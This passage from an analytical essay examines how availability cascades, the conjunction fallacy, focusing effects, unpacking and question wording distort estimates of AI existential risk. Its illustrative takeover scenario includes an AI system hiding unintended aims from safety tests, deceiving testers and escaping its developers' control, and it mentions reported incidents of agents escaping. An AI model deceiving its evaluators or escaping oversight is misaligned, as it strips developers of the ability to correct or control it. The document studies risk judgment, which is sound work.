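| Britain | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

In the United States, right-leaning outlets mentioned deliberate misuse in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning outlets. They mentioned economic, social or environmental harm less often, in 25.7% of articles compared with 36.7%. In articles about unsafe or faulty AI systems, left-leaning outlets described systems that don't work well enough, such as chatbots with safeguards that users can easily break, while right-leaning outlets described systems powerful enough to escape control or wipe out humanity. Readers on the right may therefore have come across more stories about extinction, although the study has no separate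 count of them. Even so, political views did not predict overall concern in Travis M.'s late 2025 survey.

These studies miss some news coverage. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified for the six-country comparison, partly because many were behind paywalls. Both samples end in October 2024, so they include no coverage of the 2026 incidents.

News coverage and public concern overlap to some extent. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried Travis M.'s respondents most, and present harms also received more coverage than existential ones. Coverage may have produced this ranking, but editors also choose subjects that already worry their readers, and present harms produce more events to report.

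### When repetition makes a claim credible

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how repeating a claim about a risk can lead more people to believe and repeat it. When someone says publicly that a thing is dangerous, people who hear the claim can recall it more easily, so they find it more plausible. Some of them repeat it, which makes it easier for others to recall. People who know little about the subject take others' apparent belief as evidence, and those who have doubts may keep quiet to protect their reputations.

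Roy-Stang and Davies use "availability cascade" as another name for the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it several times, even when it contradicts what one already knows. That effect can occur in one person who reads the same headline every morning, whereas a cascade in Kuran and Sunstein's sense requires many people who influence each other.

A cascade can mislead even careful people. In an example with invented numbers, several AI researchers announce in turn whether a new system is dangerous. Each starts from even odds and runs a private test that is right two times out of three, so a result of "dangerous" has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a result of "safe" has one of one half.

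The first two tests indicate danger, and both researchers say so. The third test indicates safety, but the third researcher has heard the first two announcements, so the odds of danger are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, and the third researcher also announces danger. The fourth researcher can work out that the third would have announced danger whatever the test showed, and so faces the same calculation, as does everyone who follows. A hundred researchers can publicly agree on the basis of only two tests. There is a one in nine chance that the first two tests are both wrong, in which case every researcher announces that a safe system is dangerous or that a dangerous one is safe.

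This cascade depends on researchers announcing only "dangerous" or "safe". If they gave probabilities, the second would say 80% and the third 67%, and everyone else could tell that the third test had given the opposite result. Collecting estimates before the experts hear from one another would prevent the cascade.

Kuran and Sunstein supported their theory mainly with historical cases, such as the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. It is hard to tell a cascade from a reasonable response to shared evidence in such cases. The same is true of AI-risk specialists, a small community whose members have grown more concerned together. They may have influenced one another, or they may all have read the same incident reports. Pressure to conform could also suppress either scepticism or concern. A sceptic might keep quiet at a company that stresses safety, and so might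 a worried researcher in a university department where colleagues consider talk of extinction foolish.

Some evidence suggests that people can resist repeated claims. Roy-Stang and Davies cite research in which people made better judgments after being warned about misleading information or reminded to consider whether it was true. But in the 1978 study of causes of death, a warning about memorable deaths did not help. People may find it easier to question a claim than to correct an impression of how often something happens.

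### Why a detailed scenario is less probable

A scenario can mislead people even if they read it only once and have no emotional reaction to it. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories that make the subject easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake that the professional analysts made about a Russian invasion of Poland: judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For any events A and B,

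P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens)

The last term can't exceed 1, so adding B can never make the combination more probable than A.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, from 1983, concerns an imaginary woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. In one version, about 85% of participants thought Linda was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The feminist bank teller fits the description better. Roy-Stang and Davies describe this as the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge probability by how well a case matches a typical example.

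When Charness, Karni and Levin repeated the Linda problem in 2010, 58% of participants made the mistake, but only 33% did when a correct answer earned money. Many people can therefore avoid the error if they have a reason to think carefully. In the study of the letter R, however, payment made no difference. Some participants may also have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. That objection does not apply to the analysts, because each group saw only one version of the question.

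The following AI scenario uses invented probabilities. Each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2035, companies build AI systems that can do nearly all AI research | 60% | 60% |
| 2. One of these systems develops aims its developers did not intend | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Safety tests fail to reveal those aims | 50% | 12% |
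| 4. The system escapes its developers' control | 30% | 3.6% |
| 5. People never regain control | 40% | 1.4% |
| 6. The system escaped by using a stolen password | 25% | 0.36% |

The stolen password makes the escape easier to picture and may make the story more convincing, but it also makes the story only a quarter as probable. The catastrophe doesn't depend on the password, because the system could have escaped in some other way. Someone estimating the probability of catastrophe should therefore leave that step out.

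Breaking a scenario into steps can also produce an estimate that is too low. A common mistake is to judge each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who forgets that the system in step 5 has already deceived its testers and escaped might put the chance of never regaining control at 10%, which would lower the probability of the first five steps from 1.4% to 0.36%. Using many steps can lower the estimate too. A sceptic who divides a story into 20 steps and gives each a seemingly generous 90% ends up with only 12%.

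### Many routes to the same outcome

People who think the risk is high can reply that no single story has to come true. The probability of catastrophe covers every route to it, including ones nobody has thought of, so it must be at least as high as that of the most likely story. Yudkowsky's example of seven independent dangers relies on the same reasoning.

How much the other routes add to the total probability depends on which steps they share. Suppose each route has the 1.4% probability of the first five steps above. If the routes are independent, the total soon becomes large as more are added. But most routes to an AI takeover probably require very capable systems with unintended aims, which are steps 1 and 2. In the last column of the next table, all the routes share those two steps and are independent after that.

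| Number of routes | Total if fully independent | Total if all share steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| 50 | 51.6% | 22.9% |

With ten routes, sharing steps makes little difference. The total is about eight times the probability of the single story, so the reply largely succeeds. With fifty routes, the shared steps matter a great deal, because the total cannot exceed 24%, the probability that steps 1 and 2 both happen, however many routes someone imagines.

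These relations can be used to check whether an expert's estimates are consistent. An expert who gives 5% to one detailed takeover story and 3% to AI catastrophe by any route has committed the conjunction fallacy. Giving 2% to both implicitly assigns zero probability to every other route. In this example, disagreement between experts would affect the total most if it concerned the steps that all routes share. Halving the probability of unintended aims from 40% to 20% halves the total however many routes there are, while ruling out one route of fifty barely changes it.

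## How one prominent feature comes to stand for the whole risk

An estimate of AI risk has to cover many routes to catastrophe and the steps in each. Few people can keep all of these in mind at once, so a single feature of the risk can take up most of their attention. This feature, called the focal attribute, gets more weight than it deserves. It need not be vivid or recent, and can be just a number in a table.

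### Answering an easier question

People often answer an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. Kahneman and Frederick, in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), call this attribute substitution. In the availability heuristic, people judge frequency by ease of recall, and in the Linda problem, they judge probability by resemblance.

*Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) describes an earlier study in which college students said how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the correlation between the two answers was 0.12. When the dating question came first, it was 0.66. The order of the questions can't have changed how much dating mattered to the students' lives. With the number of dates fresh in their minds, the students apparently used it to help answer the harder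 question of how happy they were.

Careful thought could catch such substitutions but often doesn't. Kahneman's Nobel lecture explains that impressions form involuntarily and that people normally check them only loosely before stating them as judgments.

An AI researcher asked for the probability of existential catastrophe might instead judge how impressive the latest AI systems are. This would bias the estimate if danger had not risen as fast as capability, for instance because safeguards had improved faster than the systems.

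### The focusing illusion

Schkade and Kahneman studied what happens when people compare two things that differ in one obvious way. They recruited 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in Southern California. Each student rated either their own life or the life of a student with similar values and interests at one of the other universities. They rated life overall and 11 aspects of it on a scale from −5 to +5.

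The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after adjustment for demographic differences.

| Aspect | Students rating their own lives | Midwestern students' predictions | Californian students' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
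| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Californians were more satisfied with their climate but no more satisfied with their lives, though students in both regions had predicted they would be. Schkade and Kahneman call this error the focusing illusion, in which people judging a whole give too much weight to the part they are attending to.

Two further results support this explanation. Students who rated someone in the other region considered climate more important to that person's well-being (3.28 on a five-point scale) than students who rated someone in their own region did (3.06). The predicted gap in overall satisfaction also disappeared once the researchers accounted for predicted satisfaction with winter weather.

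The second result could have another explanation. Predicted satisfaction with cultural opportunities also made the gap disappear, and Schkade and Kahneman concede that a general belief in California's superiority may have raised many of the ratings together. Merely mentioning a feature also may not be enough to make people give it more weight. Half the students had been told that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being, but this did not change how important they considered climate.

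Familiarity may weaken the illusion. In a questionnaire that Schkade and Kahneman gave to 119 students, those who had never known a paraplegic expected paraplegics to be in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative expected a bad mood 20% of the time and a good mood 53% of the time. People who know a paraplegic see much of that person's life that has nothing to do with the disability. Researchers who work with AI systems every day might likewise see more than the feature that makes the news, although nobody has that kind of familiarity with an existential catastrophe.

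### A model of focusing

The economists Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that people pay more attention to an attribute the more the available options differ on it. The value that a person perceives in an option is then

perceived value = g(Δ₁) × u₁ + g(Δ₂) × u₂ + … + g(Δₙ) × uₙ

Here u is the benefit an option provides on each attribute, and Δ is the spread between the best and worst options on that attribute. The function g turns the spread into a weight, and a larger spread always gives a larger weight. The benefit the person actually gets is the unweighted sum of the u's.

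Suppose a donor scores two AI-safety grants on five attributes. Grant A promises a large reduction in the probability of extinction and little else. Grant B does moderately well on the other four, which include training researchers and improving safety tests. Real grantmakers may not score proposals this way.

| Attribute | Grant A | Grant B | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
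| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Plain sum | 18 | 22 | |
| Sum weighted by spread | 104 | 76 | |

Grant A scores 10 on the first attribute and 2 on each of the other four, for a total of 18. Grant B scores 2 on the first and 5 on each of the other four, for a total of 22, so B is better. If the donor weights each attribute by the spread between the two grants' scores, A's total becomes 8 × 10 + 4 × (3 × 2) = 104 and B's becomes 8 × 2 + 4 × (3 × 5) = 76, so the donor chooses the worse grant.

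People are too ready to choose an option with one large advantage over an option with several small ones. Kőszegi and Szeidl call this a bias toward concentration. In their example, a laptop costs either $899 now or $39 a month for 24 months. The instalments total $936, but a buyer may still prefer them because the single large payment attracts more attention than any of the small ones.

The strength of the bias depends on how steeply the weights rise with the spread. A leads by 8 points on one attribute and trails by a total of 12 points across four others, so the donor picks A only if the first attribute has more than 1.5 times the weight of each of the others. If the weights equal the spread, the ratio is about 2.7 and A wins. With the square root of the spread, the ratio is 1.6 and A still wins, but with the cube root it is 1.4 and B wins. Kőszegi and Szeidl know of no direct evidence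 on the exact shape of the function.

The result also depends on how the donor divides up the benefits. If the four smaller attributes are combined into one called "other benefits", A scores 10 and 8 while B scores 2 and 20. The spreads are now 8 and 12, and B wins by 256 to 176. Adding up the small benefits before comparing the grants therefore removes the error. A weakness of the model is that it takes the list of attributes as given, so someone could make it predict either grant by choosing the list.

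One prediction that is easier to test is that a third option nobody picks can change the choice between the other two by changing the spreads. Suppose the donor also receives grant C, which scores 2, 9, 0, 0 and 0. C comes last on either method of counting, but it raises the spread on the second attribute to 7 and on the last three to 5, and B now beats A by 126 to 124. *Differences Attract* (Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström, 2016) reports a controlled experiment in which participants made inconsistent choices more often when the researchers added options that went unchosen but widened the spread on an attribute.

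The model is harder to apply to an improbable catastrophe. Kőszegi and Szeidl designed it mainly for choices with certain outcomes, and in their extension to uncertain ones, attention depends on the average outcome. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 points and has a probability of 0.38%, the average loss is only 3.8 points, so this version would predict that people neglect extinction. In a rival model by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, people compare the options separately in each possible state of the world, so an extreme outcome can attract attention even if it is improbable. Kőszegi and Szeidl acknowledge that their version misses many patterns in how people think about risk.

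### Candidates in AI risk

A single probability of extinction is an obvious candidate for a focal attribute, since it fits into a headline and makes it easy to rank people by their estimates. It leaves out when the catastrophe might come, how uncertain the estimate is, and disasters short of extinction. It also leaves out how far anyone can reduce the risk, which matters most to a funder. A donor can do nothing about a 5% risk that no project can change, but funding a project that halves a 1% risk lowers the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point.

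The surveys of AI researchers and the 2022 tournament asked for such probabilities, but they were not designed to test whether experts then rely on them too heavily. A study could test this by having AI-risk specialists rank several policies that differ in their effects on extinction and on other harms. If adding a policy that nobody chose changed the ranking of the rest in the way the focusing model predicts, that would be evidence of the bias.

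Scores on tests of AI capability may also come to stand for the whole risk. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that an AI system solves. A task-length score is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. Neither score shows whether a system has aims its developers did not intend, whether safeguards would hold, or whether people could regain control. A 50% success rate is also little help in predicting how a system would do on tasks where one failure would expose it.

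In the five-step takeover story with a total probability of 1.4%, a capability score bears most directly on the first step, building AI systems that can do nearly all AI research. Raising that step's probability from 60% to 100% raises the total only to 2.4%. An AI researcher who doubled or tripled the estimate after seeing a new record score would be giving the score too much weight, unless capability also makes the later steps more likely. It may well do so, because a more capable system could be better at deceiving its testers. Low scores can also mislead. Someone who focuses on a simple puzzle that AI systems cannot solve may overlook how much else they can do. None of the studies of focusing described above tested how much weight AI experts give such scores when judging risk.

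The type of failure most recently in the news could also come to represent AI risk as a whole. After the break-in at Hugging Face, that type was the escape of AI agents from their developers' control. Someone who thinks mainly of escapes will leave out deliberate misuse and gradual harms such as the concentration of power.

News coverage can encourage this. In July 2026 Semafor reported on the OpenAI incident and then cited the finding that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results. The only example it named was dangerous capabilities. The experts had answered in the autumn of 2025, and several of the risks they rated highly have little to do with escaping agents, but readers could easily think the figure was about the incident.

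The same study comes closest to showing that experts worry too much about prominent risks. All participants chose the three AI risks that worried them most, but experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so the two rankings came from different sets of people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that excessive or unsafe reliance on AI came eighth of 24 by number of choices but only twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that salience may explain the difference, or that the experts may have cared about something the severity scale did not capture. The answers date from 2025, so they cannot show any effect of the 2026 incidents.

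### When a list raises the total

Listing the parts of a risk is a natural way to correct for too much attention to one of them, but it can introduce another error. Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. People usually judge a description that names several possibilities to be more probable than a general one that covers the same cases, an effect psychologists call unpacking.

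In support theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis depends on the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it and for its alternative:

judged probability = support for the hypothesis ÷ (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative)

Suppose an AI-risk specialist's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 1 and support for "it does not" is 9. The judged probability is 1 in 10, or 10%. Now suppose a questionnaire describes the catastrophe as occurring "through misuse, loss of control, accident or any other cause". If the named causes bring more reasons to mind and support for catastrophe rises to 2, the judged probability becomes 2 in 11, or about 18%. If the questionnaire instead named ways of avoiding catastrophe, such as regulation or better safeguards, support for the alternative might rise from 9 to 19, and the judged probability would fall to 1 in 20, or 5%.

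Trained professionals show the effect in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. One group gave probabilities for two named illnesses and for "none of the above", and put 50% on the last. The other group's list named three more illnesses. This group put a total of 69% on those three and "none of the above", although together they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The second group also gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, a probability of 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

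In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which together covered every possibility:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

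The total should have been 100%. In a group of 149 medical students, half estimated the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half estimated the chance that he would die during it. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The error therefore appears when people judge one specific possibility against a group of unnamed ones.

It can also change decisions. Another 148 medical students decided whether to order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. Of those whose case notes mentioned sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% ordered the scan. When the notes also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did, even though the facts about the patient were the same.

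Naming examples of an event can lower people's estimate of its total probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students about everyday events, such as whether a girl who loves stuffed animals hates some types of pets. Across all the items, the average estimate was 56.2% when the question named no example. Naming a typical example left it almost unchanged at 57.3%, but naming an untypical one, such as horses in the pet question, reduced it to 44.6%. The researchers suggest that people sometimes average the plausibility of the examples instead of adding up their probabilities. The effect was clearer across participants than across the seven items in the analysis, so it may depend on the examples.

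A questionnaire that illustrated AI catastrophe with far-fetched stories might produce lower estimates than one that gave no examples. A list of plausible dangers could raise estimates, and the increase would not always be a mistake, because the list may remind people of dangers they had forgotten. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend listing the alternatives at the same level of detail, so that people don't compare one specific possibility with a vague "everything else".

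### Twenty-four risks, rated one at a time

The 2026 study of 272 experts used a long list of this kind. Its 24 categories came from a review that sorted 1,725 risks described in 74 earlier frameworks. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Only the first-round answers were independent of other participants' views and so protected against cascades.

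For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level included a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something such as democracy or privacy. Participants did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific precautions, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take cost-effective ones.

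These were the five risks with the highest average severity. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
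| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of these five risks means little, because their average severity differed by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale and the intervals overlap. Even with mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

The "18 of 24" in the headlines counts the risks whose average reached 10% under business as usual. The researchers chose 10% only as a convenient threshold for comparison, and they warn that small changes in the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. The interval for false information already includes values above and below 10%.

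Other features of the study could have raised the figures. Participants were AI-risk specialists in a broad sense, including policy advisers and technologists. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Participants rated only risks in their own fields, which may have unusually concerned them. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They disagreed most about what probability to give the catastrophic level, and an average doesn't show that disagreement.

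The researchers report that the estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose test, because an estimate of 10% would pass it even if the true probability were 1%.

Support theory suggests that rating each risk separately might have raised the estimates, as it did among the physicians. We can't tell from the study whether this happened, because no group of participants estimated the probability of AI catastrophe as a whole. The 18 probabilities add up to more than 100%, but this isn't a sign of error, because several AI catastrophes could happen in the same five years, whereas the heart patient could have only one of the four outcomes.

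### From 18 risks to one total

The study's researchers warn against calculating an overall chance of catastrophe as if the 18 risks were independent, since the catastrophes are probably correlated. If each risk had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none did would be 0.9^18, or 15%, so the chance of at least one would be 85%. The study's participants never gave this figure.

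Correlation matters more in some forms than in others. In every row of the next table, each of the 18 risks still has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| How the risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All independent | 85% |
| Two equally likely futures: each risk has a 20% chance in one and none in the other | 49% |
| A dangerous future with a probability of 20%: each risk has a 50% chance in it and none otherwise | 20% |
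| The 18 catastrophes always occur together | 10% |

Competition might lead companies to release AI systems before testing them properly, which would make accidents, cyberattacks and false information more likely at the same time. The categories also overlap. The researchers note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". One attack could then count as two catastrophes, and treating the two as independent would overstate the chance that at least one happens.

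The 10% line has the opposite effect because it is a minimum. If the risks were independent, the total would rise from 85% to about 93% using the actual averages for the five risks in the earlier table, 10% for the other 13 above the line, and 5% for the remaining six. But the average estimates may be too high. If each of the 18 risks had a true probability of 1%, the total would be only 17%, even if they were fully independent.

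For anyone interested in extinction, the definition of catastrophe matters more than any of these adjustments. A cyberattack that cost 100 billion dollars and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in this study. The researchers first set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars but raised it after a pilot test because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year. They note that forecasting tournaments using a much stricter definition, about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. If each of the 18 risks had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster on that scale, the chance of at least one such disaster would be at most 1.8%, however the risks were related.

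## How question wording, answer formats and suggested numbers change estimates

The 272 experts who rated AI risks in 2025 divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. An expert who uses whole points can't give catastrophe a chance between 0 and 1%, such as 1 in 10,000. The answer format can therefore shift an estimate, as can the wording of the question and any numbers people see beforehand.

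### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest measured effect of this kind comes from a survey of the public. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about the same catastrophes as the superforecasters and domain experts. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction through AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the domain experts (6% and 3%).

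The institute then questioned people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after the examples | First answer ÷ second |
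|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction through AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. A government weighing costs against benefits would reach very different conclusions from the two answers.

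The experiment doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, gives one reason to distrust the percentages. He thinks people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few events in daily life are that rare. He recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

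The second set of answers may be no better, because the examples could have pulled people towards tiny numbers. The institute checked this by repeating the survey without the rarest examples, and several respondents then chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction through AI is extremely unlikely. If so, "1 in 30 million" is not a reliable measure of what they believed.

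A few extreme answers can produce some effects of this kind. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments showing that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each pathway to it. They found that a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. A small group can't explain the institute's result, because a median of 1 in 30 million means that at least half the respondents gave that figure or a lower one.

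The Forecasting Research Institute also changed two things at once, the examples and the answer format. Commenters on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested ways to test them separately. One group could see the rare events with their probabilities written as percentages, and another could see only common events and answer in the 1-in-X format. The commenters disagreed about which change mattered more. One argued that people meet "1 in a million" when they hear about lotteries and percentages when they hear about elections, so the format alone suggests a range.

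Denes-Raj et al. report that people judge an event less likely when its chance is written as 1 in 20 than when it is written as 10 in 200, although both are 5%. But people in those experiments judged a chance they were given, whereas the institute's respondents had to produce a number themselves.

Examples can also make an estimate higher and more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, and Karger said he did not know whether such examples help on average.

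As of September 2024, the institute had not tested the second format on superforecasters or domain experts, so no one knew how far their estimates would fall.

### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

A smaller survey compared answer formats without showing any examples. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, is to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment. They answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button marked with a range. Across all formats, the average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

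People who used buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who ran the polls with AI Impacts, suggests that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If so, the choice of ranges matters as much as the use of buttons. Kestin and Soares asked the audience of a public event the AI researchers' extinction question, offering seven ranges and labelling the lowest "under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". The superforecasters' 0.38% and the domain experts' 3% would both fall into that range, so the results wouldn't show the eightfold difference between them.

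Respondents then read one of eleven arguments and estimated the risk again. Those with sliders changed their answers more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. Some of the changes were therefore likely accidental. In the main poll, 20% of all respondents raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

Estimates also depended on whether the arguments came with counterarguments. In the first poll, which included counterarguments to each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and estimates went up on average. One of the eleven "arguments" was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, although it did little to raise their estimates. AI Impacts calls the work small and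 scrappy and did not check it carefully for errors, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

### Wording in the surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers might be expected to read questions about their own subject more carefully. Yet the surveys by Grace and colleagues, which assigned versions of some questions at random, contain wording effects too. In 2023 the question about extinction or severe disempowerment had three versions:

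| Cause and deadline in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Future AI advances", within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a deadline should lower the answer, and the mean did fall slightly. The last row is harder to defend, because every catastrophe that comes from an inability to control advanced AI also comes from AI advances, so the narrower cause can't be more probable than the broader one. The AI researchers made the same kind of mistake as the analysts who judged an invasion of Poland. The 2022 survey had produced the same two medians, 5% and 10%. Loss of control may bring a specific story to mind, while "future AI advances" may also make people think of medicines and better software.

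However, the doubling of the median exaggerates the difference. People like round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10% but hardly anyone answers 7%. If 51 people in a hundred answer 5% or less and 49 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two people move from the lower group to the higher one, the median jumps to 10%. The means in the table differ by only about a fifth. The same caution applies to the AI researchers' median, which doubled between 2023 and December 2024 while the mean rose by only about an eighth.

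The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. In 2023 one group of AI researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated when every occupation could be fully automated, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation.

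Respondents asked about occupations first considered several specific ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have left them thinking of a difficult case. They may also have considered whether society would let machines take over a job, although the question was about what machines could do. In the December 2024 answers, the dates were 2042 and 2098, which narrowed the gap to 56 years.

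A third difference is whether respondents supply years or probabilities. Some AI researchers received fixed probabilities and supplied the years in which a development would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others received fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. Fixed dates produced later forecasts, even though both methods should trace the same curve. A person who puts the 50% point in 2047, for example, should give 50% when asked about 2047. Grace and colleagues combine the two formats in their published dates, which averages the two sets of answers without resolving why they differ.

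### When a different answer is correct

Some wording changes should alter the answer because they change what is being asked. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 when they had to assume that AI as capable as people, or similarly transformative, would arrive by 2070. That assumption removes one of the main reasons for a low estimate, so the increase is not evidence of bias.

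The clearest case comes from a later Forecasting Research Institute project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Rodriguez and Harris report that the concerned group started at 25% for a catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group at 0.1%, a ratio of 250. Both groups then considered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives medians for this question of 40% in the concerned group and 30% in the sceptical group.

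The sceptics' figure was 300 times their earlier one, but the two estimates were consistent. Much of their disagreement with the concerned group was about timing, and a question with a deadline of 2100 makes that look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous. A newspaper that reported only the 0.1% would mislead readers into thinking the sceptics expected AI to be harmless.

### The pull of a number already seen

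Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen, even when that number is irrelevant. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. Each person said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

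Psychologists express the strength of the pull as

anchoring index = difference between the median estimates ÷ difference between the anchors

The anchoring index here is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 36%. An index of 0% would mean the anchor had no effect, and 100% would mean estimates moved as much as the anchor did.

Psychologists offer two explanations for anchoring. People may start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a number that seems plausible, which leaves them too close to where they began. They may also consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. An AI-risk specialist who considers whether the risk could be 50% will think of reasons for a high estimate and still have them in mind when picking a number.

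Anchors also affect estimates of danger. In the 1978 study of causes of death, a second group started from 1,000 deaths by electrocution instead of 50,000 on the roads, and its estimates for other causes were generally lower. Both starting figures were true, so an anchor can distort other estimates without being false or random.

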